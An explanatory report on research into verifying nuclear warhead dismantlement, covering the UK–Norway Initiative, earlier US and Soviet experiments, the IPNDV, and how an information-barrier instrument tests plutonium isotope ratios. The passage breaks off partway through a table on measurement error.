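# Research on verifying nuclear warhead dismantlement: the UK–Norway Initiative and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification

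## What must an inspector confirm when a warhead is dismantled, and why is it difficult?

Verifying the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead means giving outsiders good grounds to believe that a state has taken the warhead apart, without teaching them how to build one. No treaty that binds a nuclear-armed state requires such verification. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, would require a nuclear-armed state that joined to eliminate its arsenal under verification, but none has joined. The United States and Russia have dismantled warheads for decades, but at their own sites and with their own staff, so other governments have had to take the results largely on trust. Since 2007, two research programmes have tried to work out how inspectors could check dismantlement. The UK–Norway Initiative paired the UK, which has nuclear weapons, with Norway, which does not,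 and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification later involved many more governments.

The host is the state whose warheads and sites are inspected, and the inspecting party is the state or body that inspects them. The treaty accountable item is the object that an agreement counts and inspectors follow. For dismantlement, this has to be the warhead or a part of it that holds the fissile material, which is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose atoms split in the explosion. *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime* (Heireng and Enger, 2010), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reduces the inspector's job to confirming that the weapon contained the right fissile material to begin with, that nobody diverted any of it along the way, and that all of it was destroyed or put in suitable storage. These checks would be manageable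 if the inspector had free access to the material throughout, but the inspector will not have it.

### From the base to the pit store

Most modern warheads work in two stages. A shell of high explosive compresses a sphere of fissile material, the pit, and the resulting fission explosion sets off fusion in an adjacent chamber, the secondary. Engineers call these parts, and anything else essential to the detonation, the physics package. The US Department of Energy considers a warhead dismantled once its explosives have been separated from its fissile material. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010) used open sources to reconstruct how the United States and Russia dismantle warheads, though they found much less on Russia. They wrote their report, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, for VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification.

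Dismantlement starts when the armed forces retire a weapon and take it off its missile or aircraft. Inspectors would like to be present at this point, because an object that comes off a missile on active duty is very probably a real warhead. According to Cliff and colleagues, a 1997 US Department of Energy study suggested that inspectors might have to start tracking a warhead as early as its deployment site. Hosts have a strong reason to refuse this access. Their nuclear weapons are a last resort that must survive to the end of a war, so they guard the weapons' locations and exact numbers more closely than most other military secrets.

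In the United States, the warhead then goes into a Defense Department store. The Department of Energy takes custody of it and drives it to the Pantex plant in Texas, where it waits in an earth-covered bunker. In Russia, a directorate of the Defence Ministry moves batches of warheads, usually by rail, to a central store and later to a disassembly plant. At this stage, the inspector must confirm that the container is the same one and that nobody has opened it. As Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) point out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the host also has other information to protect here, including its schedules, its floor plans and how its security systems work.

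Pantex staff check a warhead with gamma-ray or neutron detectors within 72 hours of its arrival. They also X-ray it for safety, to look for cracked explosives and check the positions of switches and valves. The plant therefore collects much of the evidence a foreign inspector would ask for, for its own purposes, but it cannot share that evidence. Each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, and the surrounding materials absorb them in characteristic ways, so a physicist could use a complete spectrum to estimate the composition, amount and shape of the fissile material.

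Technicians next move the warhead to a bay and remove whatever parts its design includes, such as a parachute, tail fins, a firing unit or tritium containers. Then they lift out the physics package. The inspector needs to know which container now holds the fissile material and that the others hold none. Persbo and Bjørningstad also ask how an inspector who did not watch the work can tell that the parts came from this warhead and not from a hidden stash. The host may need to keep secret the existence of certain components, as well as their shapes and weights.

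In the decisive step, workers in a specially built cell separate the warhead's explosives, secondary and pit. The United States stops counting it as a warhead at this point. No host will let foreign inspectors watch this step, so they must wait outside. Because the complete process takes between five days and three weeks, they must also be confident that the building stays secure overnight. Even dirt from the building is sensitive, because traces of contamination can reveal the isotopic composition of the material handled there. Safety rules for the explosives also restrict what visitors may wear and carry, and an inspector who doesn't know these rules in advance could easily mistake them for obstruction.

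Pantex staff seal the pit in a steel container and store it on site. The secondary goes to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and staff burn the explosives and deform any secret non-nuclear parts before disposal. The fissile material therefore follows two routes, and an inspector who tracks only the pit misses the uranium in the secondary. Russia reduces its uranium components to shavings, converts them to oxide and later dilutes the uranium. An inspector would want to confirm the quantities at each step, but weighing and analysing the end products could allow him to work out what each warhead contained. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) notes that, throughout the process, answers that are harmless individually can become sensitive when an inspector combines them.

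### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks for and forbids

This secrecy is partly national policy and partly international law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, classes the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states and all its other parties as non-nuclear-weapon states. Article I forbids the five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone, or helping or encouraging a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article II forbids the other states from receiving or making nuclear weapons. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a wider disarmament treaty, covering weapons of every kind, "under strict and effective international control".

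Heireng and Enger read those last words as requiring that nuclear disarmament itself take place under international control, and conclude that nuclear-weapon states checking one another would not be enough. The wording is looser than that, since the phrase most naturally applies to the wider treaty and the article does not name an inspecting body. But their political point still holds, because states that have renounced nuclear weapons are unlikely to be convinced by a disarmament process that none of them, and no international body, was allowed to observe.

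If a Norwegian inspector learns the mass and shape of a British pit, Britain may have breached Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by revealing them, and Norway may have breached Article II by receiving them. Nobody has settled exactly where a breach begins. Persbo and Bjørningstad ask whether an accidental leak counts as assistance, and whether information about non-nuclear components would count at all. On the strictest reading, they think, the risk of admitting international inspectors would probably be too great. Using inspectors from another nuclear-weapon state would ease the legal difficulty, but the host would then be opening its plant to a possible military rival.

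Chemical disarmament never faced this obstacle, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members share the composition of the banned substances for peaceful purposes. An inspector may therefore know exactly what to look for. Heireng and Enger argue that nuclear secrecy could also be reduced. They treat the NPT's limits as fixed but think states could revise their national classification rules, since civilian experts now know a good deal about fissile materials and modern software does in hours what was once impossible. Their argument seems sound but incomplete, because the decision rests with the host states, which would bear the consequences of a mistake.

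### How to follow an object that nobody may see

Managed access is one of three practices that let inspectors work within these limits. It is planned, restricted entry to a sensitive site under rules that protect the site's secrets. In a 2009 exercise at a mock weapons plant, for example, the hosts covered sensitive objects, gave the inspectors numbered notepads, and read their notes before the pads left the secure area.

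An information barrier combines equipment and procedures to measure a secret object and release only an agreed unclassified result, usually pass or fail. The British and Norwegian prototype showed a green light if the declared radioactive material was present and a red light if it was not, then deleted its data.

Chain of custody is unbroken evidence, from seals, cameras and checks at exits, that nobody has swapped or altered an item. Norway and the United Kingdom describe an inexpensive method in which inspectors set glitter in glue on each seal and photographed it. Because the flakes fall at random, comparing a later photograph with the first shows whether the host has replaced the seal.

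### Stolen material and fake warheads

A host could cheat by sending a real warhead into the dismantlement process and diverting some of its fissile material by another route. To prevent this, inspectors maintain a chain of custody. They sweep the empty room with radiation detectors, seal it, check every person and container that goes in or out, and sweep it again at the end. This leaves gaps, because inspectors cannot seal tools that workers need during dismantlement, and a cover that hides a secret tool could also hide a shielded box. These are engineering problems, and some of them could be avoided in a purpose-built plant whose construction the inspectors had watched from the start. Norway and the United Kingdom judged that inspectors should be able to maintain the chain with high confidence once the technology matures.

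Spoofing, in which the host presents a fake and keeps the real warhead, is harder to deal with. Even perfect seals guarantee only that the fake is not swapped for another object during the process. Inspectors also need to establish that the object entering the process is the genuine declared warhead, which is known as the initialisation problem. If the host puts a lump of weapons-grade plutonium into a bomb casing, an information barrier that checks only for weapons-grade plutonium will pass it. Also testing for a minimum mass makes the fraud harder, but the two governments expected that such measurements could only ever show that an object was consistent with a nuclear weapon. Service records and serial numbers help a little, but the host supplies them.

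Persbo and Bjørningstad argue that inspectors may be able to expose a fake warhead with fairly high certainty, but cannot prove that a real one is real without opening it and comparing it with a reliable guide, which would reveal the design. They conclude that verification has to tolerate some uncertainty.

One way around this difficulty is to start the chain of custody at the base, where the object's history is evidence that it is a warhead. Another, suggested by Heireng and Enger, is to check only that the state gives up enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, because that reduces the number of weapons it can build by one, whatever shape the material was in. This makes the inspector's job much easier, but a host with plutonium to spare could hand over the metal and leave its warhead on the missile. That would defeat an agreement about warheads, though it would be acceptable under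 one about fissile material.

Cheating would still be risky for the host. In the 2009 exercise, both sides noticed moments when the host could have diverted material or introduced a fake. Norway and the United Kingdom ask whether a real host would rely on opportunities that it could not predict and that were unlikely to recur.

### What treaties have verified so far

American and Soviet negotiators mostly avoided these difficulties by counting missiles, bombers and launchers, which are larger than warheads. The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I in 1972, relied on each side's own satellites and a promise not to interfere with the other's. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced on-site inspection and exchanges of data on missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 applied both to strategic weapons. The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions, but New START restored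 them in 2010. Cliff and colleagues contrast this record, in which demands for verification have risen and fallen, with an assumption dating back to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, that those demands rise as arsenals shrink.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Its inspectors visited bases and checked how many warheads sat on deployed missiles. They could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was not nuclear. They never measured a warhead to confirm that it was genuine, and the treaty gave them no right to follow a warhead to the dismantlement plant after it left its missile.

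Even these inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but promised to respect its limits. He later offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if Washington did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and called for a new treaty that would include China. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, as reported in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

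American and Russian negotiators agreed in Abu Dhabi that same week that new talks should start soon. Nearly eight months later, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their joint declaration, they promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but included no limits, inspections or date for negotiations (Xinhua, 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*). China has more than 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang (2026) in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China still wants them to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit of its own.

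## Who began this research, and who paid for it when no treaty required it?

The United States ran the first large experiment in verifying dismantlement in 1967, five years before SALT I and a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. American, Soviet, Russian and British scientists returned to the problem several times over the next four decades. Governments usually paid because they expected an agreement to follow, or because they wanted other countries to believe that one was possible. The research did not lead to an agreement on dismantlement, but later teams built on the earlier findings.

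### Field Test 34

The US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up Project Cloud Gap in 1963 to find out whether proposed arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The United States was proposing to stop making fissile material for weapons and to move up to 60 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into peaceful use. The uranium would come from dismantled warheads, so Soviet inspectors would want evidence that the warheads were real. Field Test 34 rehearsed those inspections. The Atomic Energy Commission had to host it at its plants, but its staff doubted the test's value, according to the Commission's internal memorandum *Project Cloud Gap* (1967).

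Cliff and colleagues reconstruct the test from its declassified final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Between June and October 1967, 26 inspectors, nearly all of them serving officers with ten days' training, examined 72 objects at Pantex, of which 40 were real weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. At the lowest level of access, inspectors could only weigh an object and look at and measure its outside. At the next level they could also look through open hatches and use Geiger counters. At the third they could also take photographs and use neutron and gamma-ray detectors, and at the highest they could also study X-ray plates.

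With the lowest access, inspectors judged correctly 48% of the time whether an object was real. Calling every object real would have been correct 56% of the time. As access increased, accuracy rose to 68%, 75% and finally 80%, while the number of classified details exposed over the whole test rose from 34 to 41, 60 and 112. The last step, adding the X-ray plates, improved accuracy by five percentage points and exposed 52 more classified details. These counts overstate what a careful host would reveal, because the organisers wanted to measure the leakage and did not try to hide anything.

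The inspectors did much worse when they checked the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. They had to rely on the plants' own laboratories, where the organisers had doctored samples and rigged instruments. In one case, the organisers adjusted a mass spectrometer by remote control so that it overstated the share of uranium-235 by two per cent. Inspectors caught seven of 187 such deceptions, mostly because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes. Three specialists from the Y-12 plant caught none of the 12 they faced.

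The final report nevertheless called a 4% detection rate a substantial risk for a cheating host. This claim has some merit, because a host that had to repeat the deception 50 times would have about an 85% chance of being caught, if each attempt carried the same independent risk. But a host would make fewer mistakes with practice, and the deceptions in the test did become more effective as it went on.

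The report concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be reasonably certain that they were watching real weapons being destroyed. A purpose-built plant with tight restrictions could protect most of the secrets, but would leave inspectors with very low confidence. The report also called for inspectors to control the equipment that analysed the fissile material, preferably in their own laboratories. Half a century later, *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) judged that many of the test's concepts and conclusions remained valid.

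### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

The next important measurements came from outside the US government. In the late 1980s, Moscow wanted the START treaty to limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships. Washington had more of these missiles and argued that nobody could verify a limit. To show that verification was possible, the Soviet Union invited a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, to measure a warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea in July 1989. The team's leader, Thomas Cochran, said the US government discouraged the trip because it did not want to encourage a Soviet request to visit an American warship.

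The Americans placed a detector outside the launcher casing, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, for some 20 minutes, and kept the complete gamma-ray spectrum. Foreign scientists had never before taken radiation measurements on an operational warhead. The spectrum contained the characteristic peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and traces of another isotope indicated that the uranium had been in a reactor. According to Cliff and colleagues, most analysts think that the measurement revealed no sensitive design information. Cochran suggested that the Soviet hosts allowed only one reading because readings at several distances might have revealed how far apart the warhead's two stages were.

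Soviet scientists also flew a neutron detector past the ship by helicopter, at distances of 30 and 80 metres. They could detect a neutron source on board and roughly locate it, but they could not identify the type of warhead.

*Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) mentions a suggestion that the object on the *Slava* was not a warhead. The report reviewed British research for the Ministry of Defence on behalf of British Pugwash, a group of scientists and other experts concerned with disarmament. It offers no evidence for the suggestion, but the suggestion shows that the initialisation problem can remain even with a complete spectrum. The demonstration did not change the negotiations either. The two governments left the missiles out of START and in 1990 settled for a ceiling of 880 deployed long-range missiles, with annual declarations.

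### Two attempts in the 1990s

By 1996, the US Department of Energy was preparing for a possible third START treaty that might require the United States and Russia to dismantle warheads on a timetable. It asked experts from its laboratories and plants what inspections at Pantex and Y-12 could achieve. Their May 1997 report compared four arrangements.

| What inspectors could do | Confidence if the host shares no design data | Confidence if it does | Cost of preparations and first inspection | Cost afterwards |
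|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the stores and follow containers to and from the dismantlement area | Low | Moderate | $2.5m | $0.12m per inspection |
| Do this and also guard the perimeter of a separate dismantlement area | Moderate | High | $12m | $5.5m a year for a permanent presence |
| Check the stores, follow containers inside the area, and search its rooms before and after the work | Moderate | Moderate to high | $6.5m | $0.2m per inspection |
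| Do all of this and also watch the dismantlement, directly or by camera | Moderate | High | $6.5m | $0.2m per inspection |

Without design data, no arrangement gave more than moderate confidence, even if inspectors watched the dismantlement. This was still more hopeful than the 1967 result, but it assumed that the object arriving at Pantex was a genuine warhead, which the team thought would be very difficult to establish.

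The team also wanted more research on a way to link components to the warhead they came from. In the method Anderson and colleagues describe, inspectors would irradiate the warhead with neutrons before dismantlement, creating fission products inside it. The proportions of these products change with time, so measuring them in the extracted parts would give the date of irradiation. A matching date would be evidence that the parts came from that warhead.

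The third START treaty never came about. In September 1996, the United States and Russia had begun the Trilateral Initiative with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that non-nuclear-weapon states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The three parties wanted the IAEA to monitor surplus material from weapons programmes so that the material could never return to those programmes. Existing agreements allowed the owner to withdraw such material at any time, and the IAEA's normal measurements would have revealed classified information about the material.

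The parties decided that the IAEA would accept material in its classified form without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. This left the initialisation problem aside and made the task achievable. They thought it too slow and unambitious to wait until the owner had processed the material to remove its secrets. They also rejected having inspectors follow each warhead from its missile, or at least confirm that an object had the properties of a warhead component, because they considered both too great a risk to security and non-proliferation.

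The British and Norwegian researchers then reviewed every measurement method they could find and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore built a prototype information barrier, which keeps that data from inspectors, for measuring plutonium. They did not work specifically on uranium, which weapons also contain.

The Initiative ended in September 2002 after nearly 200 meetings. Its working group declared that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the task. This was generous, because the group had not settled how inspectors could be sure that nobody had tampered with their equipment, or what would happen if an object failed the test. The group's full report was still confidential when Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2010, so outsiders could not check its judgement.

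But political problems ended the project. The United States wanted to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement, and the new administrations in both countries had other priorities.

### Britain measures its own warheads

The British programme began with the 1998 Strategic Defence Review, in which the new Labour government promised to develop ways of verifying reductions in nuclear weapons. The government gave the work to the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which is responsible for Britain's warheads. AWE's scientists spent 18 months studying what was possible and reported in April 2000, and a longer research programme followed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* names the ministry as sponsor and presents the work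 as supporting Britain's commitment to disarmament under Article VI of the NPT.

The programme was small. According to Anderson and colleagues, AWE had three people working on it full time in 2000 and seven by the time of their review, with part-time help from other staff. It assumed that inspectors should learn no classified information, although both American studies had suggested that high confidence would require some disclosure. Its staff thought that technology had improved since then, and that starting from no disclosure would at least show them where the difficulties lay. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reinforced this caution, because terrorists might want a weapon design and so no inspector of any nationality could be allowed to learn one.

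Britain had an unusual opportunity because it was already taking warheads apart. In the mid-1990s it had retired Chevaline, a system of modified warheads and decoys built to get past Moscow's missile defences. AWE's scientists took radiation measurements at every stage of its dismantlement. They also measured the WE177 bomb, which Britain was retiring, and the Trident warhead, which remained in service.

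They found that fairly simple instruments could detect fissile material from outside a warhead, though often only from within a few metres. They could also work out how many warheads a container held, and high-resolution instruments sometimes let them estimate the mass and arrangement of the nuclear material. They warned that an inspector with the raw data might be able to reconstruct design information.

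During the dismantlement they also sampled the air and wiped surfaces in the building. The traces they collected were consistent with the materials known to be in the warhead, and such traces could help to confirm that dismantlement was taking place. Only people with full security clearance had direct access for the radiation measurements, so the results show what is physically detectable, much more than a foreign inspector would be allowed to detect.

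In May 2002, AWE staged a mock inspection of the area where it assembles and dismantles warheads. The inspection caused considerable disruption and raised security problems, but the staff concluded that hosts could give people without security clearance some carefully managed access.

American scientists took part in this work from 2000, although Britain presented it as a national effort. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers the first 15 years of the collaboration. The two countries ran two early measurement campaigns while Britain was dismantling warheads at Burghfield, and Plant deduces that the warhead must have been Chevaline. The campaigns gave the Americans a rare chance to try their instruments on a weapon from outside their own arsenal.

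Neither the British nor the American government acknowledged the collaboration until President Obama's second term. Plant partly attributes this to the George W. Bush administration's dislike of verification that did not rely solely on national capabilities, though he admits this doesn't explain why the silence lasted so long. A 1958 defence agreement lets the two countries exchange nuclear secrets, so their scientists could work on real weapons together. Plant judges that they did far more research than Britain later did with Norway, and with far less publicity.

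### Norway accepts an offer

At the 2005 review conference of the parties to the NPT, Britain reported its results and offered to work with any interested non-nuclear-weapon state. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) dates Norway's first contact to 2006. That year Norway set up a study group, which reviewed the British work, and early in 2007 the two sides met to discuss a joint programme.

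Four Norwegian institutions took part: the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority and NORSAR, which handles Norway's data for the nuclear test-ban treaty. The Ministry of Defence and AWE represented Britain. The participants agreed to study managed access and information barriers and started that year. The UK Ministry of Defence described the project as the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state, a non-nuclear-weapon state and an independent organisation to collaborate in this field.

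The independent organisation was VERTIC, which had helped to arrange the discussions and then became the Initiative's observer. It was not wholly independent of the participants financially, since the report by Cliff and colleagues lists among its funders both countries' foreign ministries and the Norwegian radiation authority, which was taking part in the research. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private American foundation, paid for the report.

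### What British ministers wanted from it

Des Browne, Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008, gives his explanation in a preface to that report. The 2005 conference had ended without an agreed final document, partly because many governments thought the nuclear-weapon states had lost interest in disarmament. Browne and the Foreign Secretary, Margaret Beckett, believed other countries would not unite against the spread of nuclear weapons unless those states were seen to make progress on disarmament, and working with Norway was one way to show such progress.

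Ministers also faced opposition within their own party. In December 2006, the government proposed to keep Trident, the submarine-launched missile that was by then Britain's only nuclear weapon system. The House of Commons approved the plan in March 2007 by a majority of 248, thanks to Conservative support, but over a quarter of Labour MPs voted against it. In June, Beckett told a conference in Washington that Britain should become a "disarmament laboratory", leading both thinking and practical work. Plant argues that verification research helped Labour's leaders present a balanced policy to the party's sceptics, because they could point to practical work on disarmament while keeping the weapons.

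The Trident vote cannot explain why the research began. The programme was already seven years old when Britain made its offer in 2005, and the founding meeting with Norway took place early in 2007. But Labour was divided long before the vote. It had fought the 1997 election on a promise to keep nuclear weapons while pressing for "mutual, balanced and verifiable reductions", and many of its MPs were uneasy about the 1998 review. So party politics may well have influenced the programme from the start, and the vote made it more useful. Plant himself does not think this is the whole truth, since the ministers involved seem to have made a hard choice with some reluctance.

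AWE also had a more practical aim. Plant (2016), who then led AWE's arms control support work, said in his talk *Arms Control Verification Research at AWE* that AWE wanted to put the government "in a position of strength" for any negotiations it might join. A state that had already studied its own warheads and buildings would know which inspections it could safely accept. This is a good reason to do the research before a treaty exists, whether or not ministers are sincere about disarmament.

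### More governments join

The US State Department founded the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington. Its members first met in March 2015. Plant considers the partnership the first case of another state using technical research on verification for diplomatic ends in the way Britain had.

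Britain had been widening its contacts abroad. It was working with Sweden's defence research agency on detecting explosives and designing a dismantlement plant. It also held at least one exchange with China's nuclear weapons laboratory in Mianyang. Neither Britain nor China has said much about that exchange.

The 2015 NPT review conference then failed to reach consensus, as the 2005 conference had. Later that year, Britain hosted the first exploratory meeting of what became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its members, Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden, worked towards a large joint exercise. By 2019, Plant expected Britain's work with Norway to continue through the Quad rather than their original initiative.

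### What it cost

British ministers gave a few spending figures in parliamentary answers. In 2008, the government expected total spending since the programme began to pass £3 million by the following spring, which suggests an average of about a third of a million pounds a year. Spending then rose to £2.227 million in 2010–11 and was £2.125 million in 2011–12. Later official figures are hard to find. In 2019, Plant estimated spending at £2–3 million a year, largely from these earlier answers.

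Plant describes this as less than 0.01% of what Britain spends on its nuclear weapons programme. That figure is too low because he compares one year of research with a ten-year nuclear budget of more than £40 billion. The budget averages about £4 billion a year, of which the research would be roughly 0.05–0.075%. His wider point still holds, since even 0.075% is less than £1 in every £1,000.

The United States paid for university research as well as work in its government laboratories. It funded two university consortia in succession, each for five years at around $5 million a year. Each grant was larger than Britain's entire annual programme. British academics worked on the subject only as subcontractors to AWE, alongside its staff, so the British government funded no technical research independent of its own weapons establishment.

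## How can an instrument test a warhead without revealing its design?

In 2007, British and Norwegian scientists began jointly developing an information barrier to establish whether a closed container held plutonium and, if so, whether it was weapons-grade. Plutonium has several isotopes, which differ in mass and in the radiation they give off. Weapon builders want plutonium-239, but reactors also produce plutonium-240, and more of it builds up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Suresh Aggarwal of India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre classifies plutonium as weapons-grade if it contains less than 7% plutonium-240 and as reactor-grade if it contains more than 18%. An instrument can therefore recognise weapons-grade plutonium by estimating the proportions of these two isotopes.

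### From gamma rays to a coloured light

Plutonium gives off gamma rays as it decays, and physicists measure their energies in thousands of electronvolts (keV). When a gamma ray stops in a detector, it produces an electrical pulse proportional to its energy. The electronics sort the pulses by size and count them to produce a spectrum, a graph of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. Each isotope's characteristic energies appear as narrow peaks above a background.

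The British and Norwegian team chose a high-resolution detector, which can separate peaks that lie close together. The UK-Norway Initiative (2009) explained in a presentation that this gives more confidence in the result and makes the instrument harder to fool.

The software then has to turn peaks into quantities of each isotope. A bigger peak does not simply mean more material, because the shape of the object and the layers around it determine how many gamma rays get out. Haugstad (2012), in *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, shows how to avoid this difficulty. With the detector in a fixed position, the rate J at which it counts the gamma rays in one peak follows the relation

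J ∝ α × K × M

where M is the mass of the isotope and K is the fraction of its gamma rays that escape. The factor α combines things the inspector can know, such as the detector's efficiency and how often the isotope emits that gamma ray. The inspector does not know K. But if the two isotopes have peaks at almost the same energy, K is almost the same for both and cancels out:

M(240) / M(239) = [J(240) / J(239)] × [α(239) / α(240)]

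Haugstad suggests using the plutonium-239 peak at 652 keV with a plutonium-240 peak at 642 or 687 keV. His study deals with the general physics, and the joint instrument's software may use different peaks. The method's advantage is that the host does not have to declare the shape of the pit.

Finally, the electronics compare the ratio with an agreed limit, show a green or red light, and erase the data. Norway and the United Kingdom express the limit as a minimum ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The equivalent maximum ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is easier to use in calculations. The instrument is light, runs on batteries and uses ordinary commercial components, and its detector is attached from outside.

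The method still works only if enough gamma rays reach the detector, and an assembled warhead may block them. For a simplified modern warhead with depleted uranium around its core, Haugstad estimates that only about one in ten billion gamma rays of 375 keV would get through the surrounding layers. With tungsten in place of the uranium, about one in 100,000 would. For a weapon like the Nagasaki bomb, even an ideal detector would record only about one such gamma ray every 100,000 hours. Gamma rays of higher energy penetrate better, but plutonium mostly emits fewer of them. The American team aboard the *Slava* recorded plutonium peaks in about 20 minutes, so some designs must let enough radiation escape. An inspector who did not know the design could not be sure that the measurement would work until technicians had removed the pit.

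### Why the exact ratio may be secret

Norway and the United Kingdom accept that a host may regard the exact isotopic composition of its plutonium as sensitive. One reason is that the composition can affect a weapon's reliability, according to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), a paper on a different measurement method. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, and a stray neutron can start the chain reaction too early. In the figures Haugstad uses, plutonium-240 makes up 6% of weapons-grade plutonium but produces about 98% of its neutrons.

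An inspector who knew the exact ratio could also combine it with a neutron count to estimate how much plutonium the pit contained. Sampson explains in a chapter on measuring plutonium that a neutron count gives the mass of a sample only if its isotopic composition is known.

A green light shows only that the ratio is on the permitted side of the limit. This protection depends on fixing the limit in advance. If inspectors could repeat the test with different limits, they could narrow the range until they found the ratio itself.

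### From cobalt-60 to plutonium

The team avoided plutonium at first because a non-nuclear-weapon state was helping to design the instrument. Instead, they built prototypes to recognise cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope common in medicine and industry. The 2009 presentation claimed that cobalt would pose all the relevant technical challenges without the proliferation risks. This was optimistic, because cobalt-60 has two strong, widely separated gamma-ray peaks and is much easier to recognise than plutonium-240, whose peaks lie among those of other isotopes. Cobalt-60 also gave the team no ratio to measure, though they considered adding cobalt-57 or another element to provide one.

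In the 2009 exercise, two prototypes detected the cobalt source that stood in for plutonium. When Norway and the United Kingdom reported to the NPT review conference in 2010, the instrument could still perform only parts of the analysis that plutonium would require. The team then developed the full analysis, and in autumn 2012 they used the instrument to measure plutonium samples at Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in the north of Scotland. The samples each weighed hundreds of grams and covered a range of isotopic ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, which monitors civil nuclear material in the European Union, were present.

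After Dounreay, the team modified the instrument to make its results more accurate. In 2014 they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised reference samples, which also covered a range of ratios. Laboratories had already established the samples' composition, so the team could compare the instrument's estimates with accepted values and assess how often it would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory.

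The two governments' 2015 account of these tests gives no error rates. It states that the instrument can confirm weapons-grade plutonium "in a laboratory environment", but describes it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. The project used no information about real weapons, so the tests could not show how the instrument would perform on one.

The team published the algorithm, and Norwegian scientists later checked it against plutonium data collected during the project. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) reported a few discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks. They also thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, which the software has to subtract before it can measure a peak. If it subtracts too much or too little, the estimated ratio may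 be wrong in the same direction every time, and repeating the measurement will not correct the error. The criticism came partly from within the project, as Reistad had been one of its presenters in 2009.

Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, then applied the algorithm to used reactor fuel, a demanding test because the fuel contains many other radioactive substances. The results agreed well with those of PC-FRAM, an established program for analysing isotopes, although the other substances caused some discrepancies. Both Norwegian teams described their results as preliminary. Together, the results suggest that the basic method is sound but that a host might be able to falsify the instrument's reading by adding other radioactive material, a possibility both teams took seriously.

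### How often would a genuine item fail?

Every measurement of radioactivity includes some random error, because the number of gamma rays reaching the detector varies by chance. An example with invented numbers shows why the size of this error matters. Suppose an agreement sets a maximum plutonium-240/239 ratio of 0.10, the host's pits have a true ratio of 0.08, and the measurement has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.01. These values make the arithmetic easy, but the limit is a little looser than Aggarwal's definition, since a ratio of 0.10 means about 9% plutonium-240.

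A genuine pit fails if the instrument overestimates its ratio by more than 0.02, or two standard errors. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, this happens about 2.3% of the time. An inspector who tests ten pits will therefore see at least one red light with a probability of

1 − 0.977¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%, although the host has done nothing wrong. If the standard error doubles to 0.02, the limit is only one standard error away. Each genuine pit then fails about 16% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure among ten rises to 82%.

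A larger measurement error also makes a fake made of the wrong plutonium more likely to pass. The table includes one such fake, with a true ratio of 0.12, and shows what happens if the agreement allows a second, independent measurement after any failure.

| Standard error | Rule | A genuine pit fails | At least one of ten genuine pits fails | The fake passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
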